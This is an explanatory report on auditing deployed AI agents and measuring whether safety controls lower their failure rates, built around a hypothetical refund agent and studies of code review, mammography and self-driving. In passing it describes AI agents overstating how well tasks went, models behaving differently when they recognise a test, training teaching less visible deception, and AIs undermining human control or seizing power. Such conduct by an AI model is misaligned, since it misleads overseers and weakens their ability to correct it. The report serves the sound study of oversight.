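People outside a company need records to check its claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors of leading AI companies get secure access to non-public information, including training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. They define four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and level 2 adds more internal information and relies less on the company's own statements. Level 4 would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

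An audit by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how limited an auditor's access to records can be. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assesses Anthropic's account of the risks from its own models. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report and could not compare it with the records behind it. They called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

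METR's *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, published in July 2026, lists the questions an outside investigation should answer, the access it might need and how investigators should share their findings. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, though Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

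Auditors want this access partly because a finished model does not contain the history of how a company built and used it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught recent incidents that arose earlier in development. It also recommends that evaluators check whether a company's monitoring covers all its uses of a model. An auditor who receives only logs chosen by the company cannot check this coverage, even if every hash is correct.

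OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised in September.

An auditor can use logs to confirm that a person approved a payment, or that a monitor was running on a given day, but the logs would not settle whether a company's risk is acceptably low. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the talk of auditing is premature given the state of the science, because companies do not make structured claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

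Cotra would also like more of the evidence to be public, but Anthropic says that some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest partially addressing this by having an AI system summarise records that are too sensitive to share, though the auditor would then have to trust the summary. They also propose that audit findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, which requires the company to record its changes.

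### Privacy, storage and logs nobody reads

Text logs take up little space. If each refund request produces 80 KB, 10,000 requests a month take up 0.8 GB, or about 5 GB over six months. Saving the agent's whole history again at every step can multiply this. The ten-step agent described earlier would store 55,000 tokens instead of 10,000. Evidence of which model wrote a reply takes more space. At the 1 KB per token that *IMMACULATE* requires, 1,000 generated tokens per request would add 10 GB a month.

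Privacy is the more serious problem. Customers' messages contain addresses, complaints and sometimes medical details, and a full trace creates another copy that thieves can steal and staff can browse. The retailer could save only an order number instead of the whole record, but staff would then depend on the order system having kept the record as it was on the day.

Tamper-evident logs can conflict with a customer's legal right to have data deleted, since removing an entry breaks the chain of hashes. One solution is to encrypt each customer's text with a separate key and include only the encrypted version in the chain. Deleting the key makes the text unreadable and leaves the hashes intact, but nobody can then reconstruct that customer's case.

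Someone then has to read the logs, and at five minutes per trace, reading all 10,000 would take 833 hours a month. Language models can do a first pass. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used them to evaluate 8,600 real transcripts of programming agents for behaviour such as overstating how well a task had gone. In a staged test, a model may behave differently because it recognises the test, a problem that real transcripts avoid.

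Suppose a model flags 80 of the refund agent's 100 wrong decisions and 3% of the 9,900 right ones. Staff would need about 31 hours to read the 377 flagged traces and would find up to 80 mistakes, compared with about four in a random sample of the same size. But the 20 wrong decisions it misses may have something in common, such as wrongful refusals of faulty goods, so the retailer should also have someone who knows consumer law read a sample of the unflagged traces.

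## Whether these measures lower failure rates in use

Suppose the retailer installs its gate, keeps full traces and corrects the errors that staff find in them. Its count of wrong refund decisions falls from 100 in June to 80 in September. The drop could come from the new measures, from a quieter month or from chance. To find out, the retailer needs to know how many requests it handled in each month and how much the error rate varies without any change in measures. It also needs a comparison with similar requests that went through without the measures.

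### Counts and rates

Suppose a retailer's AI agent failed on 100 requests in June and 80 in September. If it handled 10,000 requests in June and only 6,000 in September, its failure rate rose from 1% to 1.3%. The retailer also has to choose the right requests to count, either all those the agent received or only those it decided. If the agent received 10,000 requests in September, passed 2,000 to staff and got 80 of the other 8,000 wrong, it failed on 0.8% of the requests it received but 1% of those it decided, the same as in June.

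Public collections of AI incidents rarely record how much the systems were used, so nobody can calculate failure rates from them. Pan and colleagues use incident reports only to classify the causes of failures.

People can also disagree about what to count as a failure. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal justice to predict whether someone will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, compared false positive rates and argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another measure, calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same risk in each group. The retailer could face a similar dispute over the faulty kettle, because the agent handled it correctly under the written policy but wrongly under the law.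 It should decide what counts as a failure before it compares failure rates between months.

### Self-driving cars in California

The California self-driving records mentioned earlier count disengagements, which are exits from autonomous mode and not crashes. They also include mileage, the exposure that most AI incident reports lack. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 disengagements by four companies over two years. For each company they fitted a trend:

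expected disengagements in month t = miles driven in month t × exp(α + βt)

Here α sets the company's starting rate and β its trend. Waymo's β was −0.021, so its rate per mile fell by about 2% a month (e^(−0.021) ≈ 0.979), or 22% a year.

The simplest version of this model assumes monthly counts scatter only as much as independent random events would, with a variance equal to the mean. Real counts often scatter more, because one bad software version can cause a run of disengagements, for example, or a company can move its cars to harder roads. The researchers measured the extra scatter with a ratio, φ, which is about 1 if the simple assumption holds. For Waymo it was 2.03, so they multiplied the standard error of the trend by √2.03 ≈ 1.42, which raised it from 0.011 to 0.016.

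The intervals below follow from the corrected standard errors.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change in rate per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Without the correction, Waymo's interval would run from −4.2% to +0.1%, which looks like weak evidence of improvement. With the correction, the data are consistent with a steady fall, no change or a slight rise. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is more honest to keep monitoring Waymo than to report progress. Cruise and Pony AI still show improvement after the correction. Zoox drove only about 98,000 miles, compared with Waymo's 2.7 million, so its flat trend is weak evidence for or against improvement.

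Even in Cruise's case, the cause of the improvement is unclear. The company may have fixed its software, changed its fleet or chosen easier routes. Human drivers can also decide when to take over, so the takeover rate would fall if they became more relaxed. The rate also leaves out dangerous moments in which nobody intervened.

### Control charts for a failure rate

The retailer can use Shewhart's control chart to judge whether a month is unusual. For a share of failures, the limits are:

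p̄ ± 3√(p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

Here p̄ is the average share of requests that fail and n is the number of requests in the period. With a 1% average and 10,000 requests, the limits are the 70 and 130 failures calculated earlier, or about 0.7% and 1.3%. A September with 80 failures in 10,000 requests is within these limits, so the retailer has no good reason yet to credit its new gate with the lower count. In a December with 40,000 requests, the limits narrow to 0.85% and 1.15%.

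These limits assume that someone knows whether every decision was right. If staff instead check a random sample of 300 decisions a month, n is 300 and the upper limit rises to 2.7%. The lower limit falls below zero, so no month could count as unusually good. If the true failure rate doubled to 2%, the sample would exceed the upper limit in only about 15% of months.

Small changes take a long time to detect, even with complete checking. If the failure rate rises from 1% to 1.15%, each month's rate has about an 8% chance of crossing the limit, so the retailer would wait a year on average for the first warning. A cumulative chart, which adds up each month's deviation from the average, would usually show such a change sooner.

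Extra scatter causes the opposite problem, false alarms. A stable process crosses three-standard-deviation limits by chance about once in 370 periods. If the refund agent's failures scattered as much as Waymo's disengagements did, that would happen about once in 30 periods, and the retailer would need to widen its limits to roughly 0.6% and 1.4%.

### Drift alarms and false alarms

A control chart can't register a failure until the failure is detected. The finance team noticed in June that the agent had been using an old policy since May, and Vadlamani and colleagues point out that the correct answers for checking a deployed system's output may come late or never. Operators therefore also track what they can measure immediately, such as the kinds of request that arrive, how often the agent refuses and how often staff overrule it. A drift alarm compares recent values of these measures with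 a baseline and goes off when the difference is too large.

Drift in the inputs does not always mean more failures. Gift purchases normally make up 5% of the retailer's requests. If they rise to 16% after Christmas, an alarm on the inputs will correctly go off, but nothing needs repair if the agent handles gifts well. Failures can also rise without drift. After the policy was restored, the agent paid out 130 refunds on clearance goods, but an alarm on the inputs would not have gone off because customers were sending the same kinds of message as before.

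An alarm on the outputs might also have missed it, because those 130 refunds raised the share of approved requests by only 1.3 percentage points. If the agent normally approves 60% of 10,000 requests, the control limits are about 1.5 points above and below that rate. A separate chart for clearance goods would have shown the change almost immediately, because the agent went from approving none of those requests to approving nearly all of them.

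That favors using many charts, but each one adds false alarms. A retailer that checks 50 measures every day, each with a 0.27% chance of a false alarm, can expect about one a week. Staff who investigate a false alarm every week may start to ignore real alarms too.

Checking the same measure repeatedly also makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily for 30 days, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm if the days are independent (1 − 0.95³⁰). A sequential test limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, but it usually takes longer to detect a real change. Pan and colleagues advise choosing between methods by weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from delay. They also warn that events in a live stream depend on one another, while many standard tests assume they are independent. For example, a sale can bring hundreds of similar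 requests in one afternoon.

### How many requests a comparison needs

To test the gate itself, the retailer can compare requests that pass through it with requests that do not. If p₁ is the failure rate without the gate and p₂ the rate with it, the number of requests needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of seeing an effect where none exists. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the assumed size, which is called the power.

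| Failure rate without the gate | With the gate | Requests per group | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 | 47 and 23 |
| 1% | 0.9% | about 148,000 | 1,480 and 1,330 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | about 47,000 | 47 and 23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | about 470,000 | 47 and 23 |

To detect a halving of the failure rate, the retailer needs to see about 70 failures in total, however rare failures are. That takes about a month of requests at a 1% failure rate but nearly eight years at 1 in 10,000, by which time the supplier will probably have retired the model.

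This is a problem because the rare failures may matter most. In the earlier example, a single $40,000 mistake among 10,000 requests caused about nine-tenths of the month's loss. A month-long trial could show that the gate halves ordinary mistakes, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether the gate prevents mistakes like that one. Even a run without failures is weak evidence unless it is long, since the retailer would need 30,000 correct decisions in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

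Clustered failures increase these numbers, which would double with as much extra scatter as in Waymo's data. Someone also has to check the decisions in both groups equally carefully. At five minutes each, checking the 9,400 requests in the smallest comparison would take 783 hours. Failures that ordinary code can recognise, such as a payment above the price of the order, take much less work to count.

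### Ways to compare a live system with and without a control

The strongest design is a randomised trial, which randomly assigns requests to go through the gate or bypass it. Busy periods, difficult customers and model updates then affect both groups about equally.

In a staggered rollout, the retailer switches on the gate in different places at different times. Suppose the failure rate in France falls from 1.0% to 0.6% after the retailer switches on the gate there, while the rate in Spain, which doesn't have it yet, falls from 1.0% to 0.8%. The gate's estimated effect is the difference between the two drops, 0.2 percentage points. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the gate France would have improved as much as Spain did.

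A before-and-after study has no comparison group like Spain, so anyone relying on it would attribute the whole 0.4 points to the gate, even if half came from a better model that the supplier introduced in the same month.

Few published studies have used any of these designs to test controls on AI agents. Pan and colleagues found in September 2026 that most recent studies of agent reliability used simulated tasks or faults the researchers had created. They know of no field repository that records agents' failures together with exposure, software versions and settings. The nearest field studies come from programming and medicine. Retailers and banks may have tested controls on their own systems without publishing the results, since field data are often proprietary. The lack of public examples from customer service and finance is therefore weak evidence about whether controls work there.

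### Why benchmark results do not settle the question

Controls can prevent errors under test conditions, as the airline and retail benchmarks of policy gates showed. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) compared agents limited only by permissions with agents that also had fixed rules and an AI checker. The extra checks lowered the share of high-severity errors by 5.0 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on which agent the researchers left out of the analysis.

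A difference of that size does not carry over directly to live use, where traps may be rarer. Suppose a gate prevents six errors in every 100 benchmark tasks that each contain a trap. If only one live request in 1,000 contains a similar trap, the gate will prevent an average of 0.6 errors in a month of 10,000 requests. It can also delay or block any of the other 9,990 requests.

Guardrails can severely reduce the useful work an agent completes. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guardrails that predict the consequences of an agent's proposed action. When the researchers deliberately inverted the feedback, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 100% for safety but completed only 4.7% of its tasks. When the feedback came from trying the action in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment), it scored 82.4% for safety and completed 89.7% of its tasks. A field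 study therefore has to measure completed work as well as failures.

### Automated code review at Meta

Programming produces better field data than most work because companies already log every proposed code change. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a chain of controls on live code. RADAR sorts each change by its author and source, then applies eligibility rules, simple automated checks and a learned risk score. A language model reviews the remaining changes, which then go through deterministic checks before entering the codebase.

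The evidence covers more than 535,000 changes that RADAR reviewed. Meta's researchers compared results before and after policy changes and used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect on efficiency. They report that RADAR cut median review time by 35% compared with human review, and median time to close a change by "over 330%". A time cannot fall by more than 100%, so the second figure probably means that changes reviewed by people took more than four times as long to close.

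They also conclude that RADAR did not compromise production safety during the rollout, but this does not show that it made the code safer. RADAR handles low-risk changes by design, so its changes should fail less often than the ones left to people. If one in 1,000 low-risk changes broke something, compared with one in 50 of the others, RADAR's changes would fail one-twentieth as often even if its checks caught no faults.

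*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes another Meta system, ARCTIC, which helps programmers review their own changes. The company introduced it in stages in spring 2026, with early access for people who opted in. Because the rollout was not randomised, the researchers tracked adoption and did not estimate causal effects. They also monitored the number of defects traced to self-reviewed changes. This number will tend to grow as more people use ARCTIC, even if each change is as safe as before.

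### Twice as many code changes and no more reversals

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar shift at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer got accepted. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

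The developers started using AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After strictly controlling for anything that affected the whole company, the researchers attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI.

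Reviewers could not keep up. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so it moved much of the work to software:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and it did not rise when developers adopted AI. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

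The study cannot show whether AI review worked as a built-in control and kept the failure rate down. Everyone switched to AI review at about the same time, so there was no comparison group of developers who wrote code with AI but did not have AI review. As He and colleagues explain, their monthly controls remove the effect of the switch along with everything else that affected the whole company in a given month.

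Reversals are also an incomplete measure of failure. A reversal happens only if someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change, which may be less likely when fewer people read the code. He and colleagues warn that the measure misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They see evidence against a sudden drop in quality but cannot rule out a gradual one.

Whether failure rates fall also depends on the unit of exposure. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, developers made about 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reversals, so failures per pull request fell while failures per developer rose. Failures per pull request is the relevant measure for an engineer who wants to know whether the process is getting more careful, but a customer who has to live with the faults may care more about failures per developer.

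### Trusted election data and wrong answers

Tests of live chatbots can find many failures without showing what effect a control had. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, report a Washington Post test of six popular chatbots before the US midterm elections in November. The newspaper requested guides for addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of them.

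The chatbots frequently gave wrong information, often because they cited inaccurate websites that seemed to be partly AI-written. ChatGPT listed a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. OpenAI and Anthropic had both arranged for their chatbots to receive trusted election information, but Schaul and Duncan say this did not prevent significant errors.

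This shows the control was not sufficient, but it may still have helped. If trusted data cut the error rate from 40% to 20%, reporters would still have found hundreds of errors in 3,000 guides. To measure the effect, someone would have to request the same guides in the same week with and without the trusted data. The newspaper's error rate would also differ from the rate voters experience, because testing every county gives rural areas far more weight than their share of voters.

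Anthropic had tested one of its own election safeguards earlier in the year, checking whether prompts about the midterms caused Claude to search the web. It used more than 600 prompts, made up of over 200 questions in three versions each. Claude needs to search to learn about recent changes, such as a candidate's withdrawal. But the test didn't measure whether Claude's answers were right, and the Post's results show that a search can lead to a bad website. Testers also need to record whether search was available for each answer, since Anthropic notes that Claude can look up current information only when someone has enabled search.

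### The Swedish mammography trial

A medical trial comes much closer to the design the retailer needs. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to one of two screening processes (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the standard process, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, AI software scored each scan first, then one radiologist read the scans of women at low or intermediate risk and two read the scans of women at high risk, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software also helped the radiologists with their decisions.

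The main outcome was interval cancer, meaning breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. This is a good measure of failure because it comes from outside the screening process, so errors in the software's or the radiologists' assessments of their own work could not lower the number.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported mammography screening and 1.76 without AI, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. In absolute terms, there were 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

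The researchers designed the trial to check that AI-supported screening did not raise the rate of interval cancer by more than 20%. The result passed that test, since the upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase. It did not show that AI lowers the rate. There were only about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, so a 12% reduction is very hard to detect. By the formula above, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

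Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, was significantly higher with AI (80.5%) than without it (73.8%). *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Screening with AI did not find another 1.55 per 1,000, so its sensitivity was 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%. Most of the gain came from finding more cancers at screening, some of which might never have caused symptoms. The rate of false alarms did not differ, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI.

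The four live studies compare as follows:

| Study | Design | Exposure | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* | Before-and-after and difference-in-differences | Over 535,000 code changes | Faster review, no reported loss of safety | The company |
| *From Code Review to Code Critique* | Staged rollout with opt-in access | Code changes at Meta, spring 2026 | No causal estimate | The company |
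| He and colleagues | Staggered adoption of AI tools | 196,212 pull requests | Output doubled, share of reversals did not rise | Outside researchers |
| Gommers and colleagues | Randomised trial | 105,915 women analysed | 12% fewer interval cancers, not significant | The trial's researchers |

### Separating the control from the rest of the process

The Swedish trial compared two complete processes, so it does not show how much of the result came from the risk score, the rule for assigning radiologists or the help with reading scans. The assignment rule most resembles a built-in control. Researchers could isolate its effect by giving every radiologist the same AI help and randomising only whether one or two of them read each low-risk scan.

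Results from other trials suggest that the process around the AI matters. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD replaced one of two radiologists with AI and found 4% more cancers, while a Korean study gave AI support to radiologists working alone and found 13.8% more. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines these two with the randomised trial, which found 29% more, and gets an average increase of 13%. But it advises against using that figure because the three studies addressed different questions. They also took place in different screening programmes, which could also explain the differences in their results.

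National breast screening programmes cover more women but provide weaker comparisons. In Germany, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, while about the same share of women were recalled for further tests. Denmark's programme found 8.2 per 1,000 with AI-assisted double reading, up from 7.0, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Neither programme assigned women to AI at random, and both introduced AI as part of a wider process.

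The retailer can isolate the effect of its gate more easily than a hospital can isolate the effect of a reading rule. Suppose the gate checks all 10,000 proposals in a month and flags 145 of them. The retailer could act on the flag in a randomly chosen half of those cases and only record it in the other half. Staff would then need to check the final outcomes of only those 145 cases, because the other 9,855 would be handled the same way whether or not the retailer acted on the flags. This would greatly reduce the work of measuring what the gate prevents, though it would not reveal the mistakes that the gate misses.

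Blocking some of the flagged payments matters because a refusal can change what the agent does next. The agent may propose the right amount, give up on a valid refund or find another way to make the wrong payment. A trial in which the gate only records flagged payments would not measure these effects. But a sensible retailer would not let a $4,000 refund on a $40 order go through for an experiment. It would have to block all the largest flagged payments and run the trial on the rest, which would leave it with less evidence about the most expensive failures than about any others.

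## Whether safety engineering carries over to general-purpose AI

A retailer can test its refund gate because it can define a wrong refund. But for some work that companies might give to agents, nobody can list the right actions in advance, and researchers disagree about how much of safety engineering still applies. Suppose a battery company gives an AI agent $2 million and a year to find a cheaper material for the cathode, one of a battery's two electrodes. The agent decides what to read, which compounds to simulate, which experiments to order from outside laboratories and when to give up on an idea. The company can forbid overspending, but it cannot specify in advance which experiments the agent should order.

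### The case for borrowing from other fields

In March 2021 Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that AI developers would "get there" if they adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions. This would mean finding and ranking hazards and making the analysis easy for others to check. According to Mowshowitz's *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, Achiam said that people worried about human extinction had rejected those practices, and called this "one of the dumbest mistakes" such clever people had ever made. In 2022 he asked for a specification, hundreds of pages long, with specific behaviours and error tolerances for each area of use.

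Achiam also argued in 2023 that companies will voluntarily hand power to AI because doing so is profitable, so a plan that depends on keeping power away from AI will fail. He wanted developers to work decision by decision instead, for example by finding out how an AI can manage money without risking ruinous losses, or by limiting how much computing power it can assign to its own retraining.

Some writers still saw a use for safety engineering. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) applies hazard analysis and systems safety to extinction risks from AI. Mowshowitz thinks ordinary safety practices are necessary but doubts that they are enough. He thinks they might at least reveal problems that make a developer stop.

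In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), published by the AI-risk nonprofit MIRI, a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer describes which tools carry over. Engineers first estimate the inherent risk, which is the risk without safety measures, and then the residual risk, which is what remains with them. If the refund agent makes one $40,000 mistake a month, the inherent risk is $480,000 a year. A gate that stops 90% of such mistakes leaves a residual risk of $48,000 a year. For the research agent, nobody has the records to estimate either figure. Engineers in older industries usually have years of failure data and detailed causal models, whereas AI companies have benchmarks. The engineer concludes that traditional risk assessment mostly fails for AI smarter than people.

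The distinction between evident and hidden failures applies to both agents. A driver soon notices a flat tyre but may not discover a flat spare until they need it. A broken payment gate is also a hidden failure, so the retailer has to test the gate regularly. The engineer worries that training can turn evident failures into hidden ones, because penalising a model for visible deception may teach it to deceive less visibly. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning similarly made shortcuts less visible.

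### Constraining an AI and controlling it

David Manheim's *AI Is Not Software* (2024) argues that AI runs on software but is a different type of thing, and that treating it as software confuses debates about it. His follow-up, *Technologies and Terminology*, concedes that he misstated the case. He now agrees with a reader that AI is software in roughly the way that people are chemistry, which is true but seldom helps explain what they do.

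A commenter on the original post replied that engineers already know how to build dependable systems from parts that sometimes fail. A car can have two steering motors, each with its own controller and power supply, so that the steering fails only if both sets fail on the same drive. For AI, the commenter proposed surrounding the model with software that checks how familiar each input is and how confident the model seems. If either is too low, the software switches to a safer action, such as applying the brakes.

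The commenter thought this could control even an AI far more capable than people. Developers would freeze its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so it could not change in use. They would give it only inputs like those in its training, erase its memory after each task and stop it from coordinating with other AIs. The commenter said that such an AI "cannot betray" and would be right as often as it was in training.

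If the inputs follow the same distribution, the average failure rate should stay the same, but the model could still fail people who rely on it. A model that misbehaves on one input in a million has a 90% chance of passing a test of 100,000 inputs without a failure. If graders rewarded a mistake during training, the model will also repeat that mistake reliably.

Manheim answered that the surrounding system constrains such an AI but does not control it. He compared the situation to a factory, where managers reduce variation in what workers produce but would be wrong to think of the workers as motors. He found narrow control a strange way to make increasingly humanlike systems safe, because people react badly to it. The commenter objected that Manheim was treating AI as a person and that training could remove any such reaction. Neither offered experimental evidence.

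The distinction matters even if AI is nothing like a person. The refund agent can do financial harm only through the payment tool, so a limit on that tool works whatever the agent proposes. The limit doesn't help the customer with the faulty kettle if the agent wrongly refuses a refund, because a refusal never reaches the tool. Much of the danger from the research agent lies in its conclusions, which people will act on. Its job is also to find new things, and a filter for unfamiliar inputs would stop it whenever it did.

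### What high-reliability engineering requires

Steven Byrnes (2026) replies directly to Achiam in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do the work of very capable people on its own. From 2015 to 2021, Byrnes was a physicist at an engineering firm that built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He did not do that work himself and doesn't claim to be an expert in it.

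His colleagues knew exactly what each part had to do, such as deliver a measurement every few milliseconds with no more than a stated amount of noise. They knew the temperatures and vibrations it would face. They also had models that predicted the performance of the whole from the properties of its parts, and they tested those predictions. Suppose three parts of a sensor add independent errors of 1, 2 and 2 millivolts. The model predicts a total error of √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 millivolts. If the test shows 6 millivolts, the engineers have overlooked something, even if the customer would accept 10. These methods made it possible for the solar probe's sensor to work the first time it reached a place where nobody could test it.

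Here is how the two agents compare with those requirements:

| Requirement | Refund agent | Research agent |
|---|---|---|
| A statement of correct behaviour | The refund policy and consumer law cover most cases | Only limits such as the budget and laboratory safety rules |
| Known operating conditions | Past requests are a good guide | Its own findings keep changing them |
| A model that predicts performance from the parts | For the ordinary code, but not for the language model | For very little of the system |
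| A realistic full-scale test | Past requests, with payments switched off | A past project, whose answer the model may already know |

Even the refund agent fails on the third requirement. If it gets 1% of test requests wrong, nobody can calculate from its weights whether that error rate was to be expected, so the test cannot show whether anyone has misunderstood the system. Some organisations avoid this problem by using simpler models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* reports that tools for predicting crime, insurance claims or child maltreatment mostly still use decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-chosen inputs, and gives safety as a major reason. An engineer can read the effect of each input from such a formula, but the formula could not hold a conversation with a customer as the refund agent does.

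Byrnes illustrates the specification problem with an imaginary AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody, including Bezos, could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because none existed yet. The AI would be valuable because it could work out what nobody had written down. The research agent is valuable for the same reason, on a smaller scale.

Rabanser and colleagues identify a similar gap. The classical definition of reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. For agents, they argue, nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which demands the agent will meet or the limits of its operating conditions. They propose measuring behaviour anyway and developing the theory alongside, just as software engineers counted defects before they had models of reliability. This is reasonable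 for the refund agent, because its failures are mostly small and frequent enough to count.

Byrnes still regards the engineers' practices as the bare minimum for the first time that AIs spread through the world on their own and could seize power permanently. Like the sensor near the sun, those AIs will have to behave well on the first attempt. The specification would probably have to describe the AI's motivation instead of its individual actions, and he says he doesn't know how to write or test such a specification. He blames the companies racing to build AGI, which he thinks have neither the ability nor the culture for this work.

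### Replies to Byrnes

Several readers suggested specifying only what an AI must not do. One pointed out that the law already does this for human executives. Another recommended STPA, a hazard analysis method by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in which engineers list unwanted outcomes and the states in which outside events could cause them. To keep lightning from striking a device, for example, they design the system so that the device is never outdoors in a thunderstorm.

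Byrnes had anticipated this objection. A capable AI that follows only the letter of a list will find loopholes, however long the list is. If developers could make an AI follow the spirit of a list, one line telling it not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages.

Byrnes's argument goes too far, because a detailed list has uses besides instructing the AI. Ordinary code can enforce "no payment above the price of the order" but not "don't do bad things". For the research agent, the company can block orders for explosives and require a second laboratory to confirm each result. The argument is stronger for harms that no code can detect, such as a report that mentions the two experiments that worked and omits the 38 that didn't.

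Another reader thought engineers should aim for very high success rates on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99% chance of resisting a certain kind of attack. The reader noted that car engineering is useful even though it doesn't solve every problem that cars cause. Byrnes compared this to proving a car safe on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 km/h and then driving it fast in cold rain. He distinguishes reliability in familiar conditions from robustness to new ones, and thinks language models are better at reliability. The retailer can keep its agent in familiar conditions by sending unusual requests to staff, but the battery company can't do that without giving up most of what it is paying for.

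A third suggestion was to confine powerful AI to settings where mistakes cannot spread, such as writing mathematical proofs that people can verify. This weakens the specification argument because people sometimes need to specify only the result. The battery company cannot say how to find a good cathode, but an independent laboratory can measure the one the agent proposes. Those measurements would not cover harm the agent does during its search, or properties that nobody thought to measure.

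A reader who had worked on large cloud systems warned that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each additional nine requires far greater sacrifices than the last in money, features and speed of change. They expected competitors to overtake any company that made those sacrifices.

### The specifications that AI companies write

One commenter noted that AI companies already write enormous specifications of how their models should behave, which makes Achiam's request look less strange than Byrnes suggests. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI publishes its specification because written rules let outsiders tell a fault from an intended behaviour, and because specific guidance "reduces variation across similar prompts". OpenAI also argues that intelligence alone cannot replace the rules, because people disagree about what being helpful and safe requires.

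The document differs from an engineering specification because OpenAI does not claim its models already comply with it. It usually describes behaviour the company hopes to achieve within about three months. OpenAI acknowledges that training cannot cover every situation, and that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

Tests have also found gaps in such documents. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) put more than 300,000 scenarios to twelve models, each forcing a choice between two values. The researchers found principles that contradicted each other and wording that models interpreted differently. Where the models disagreed most, they broke the specification 5 to 13 times as often. Disagreement can therefore show a developer which passages to clarify, but it cannot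 reveal a bad rule that every model follows.

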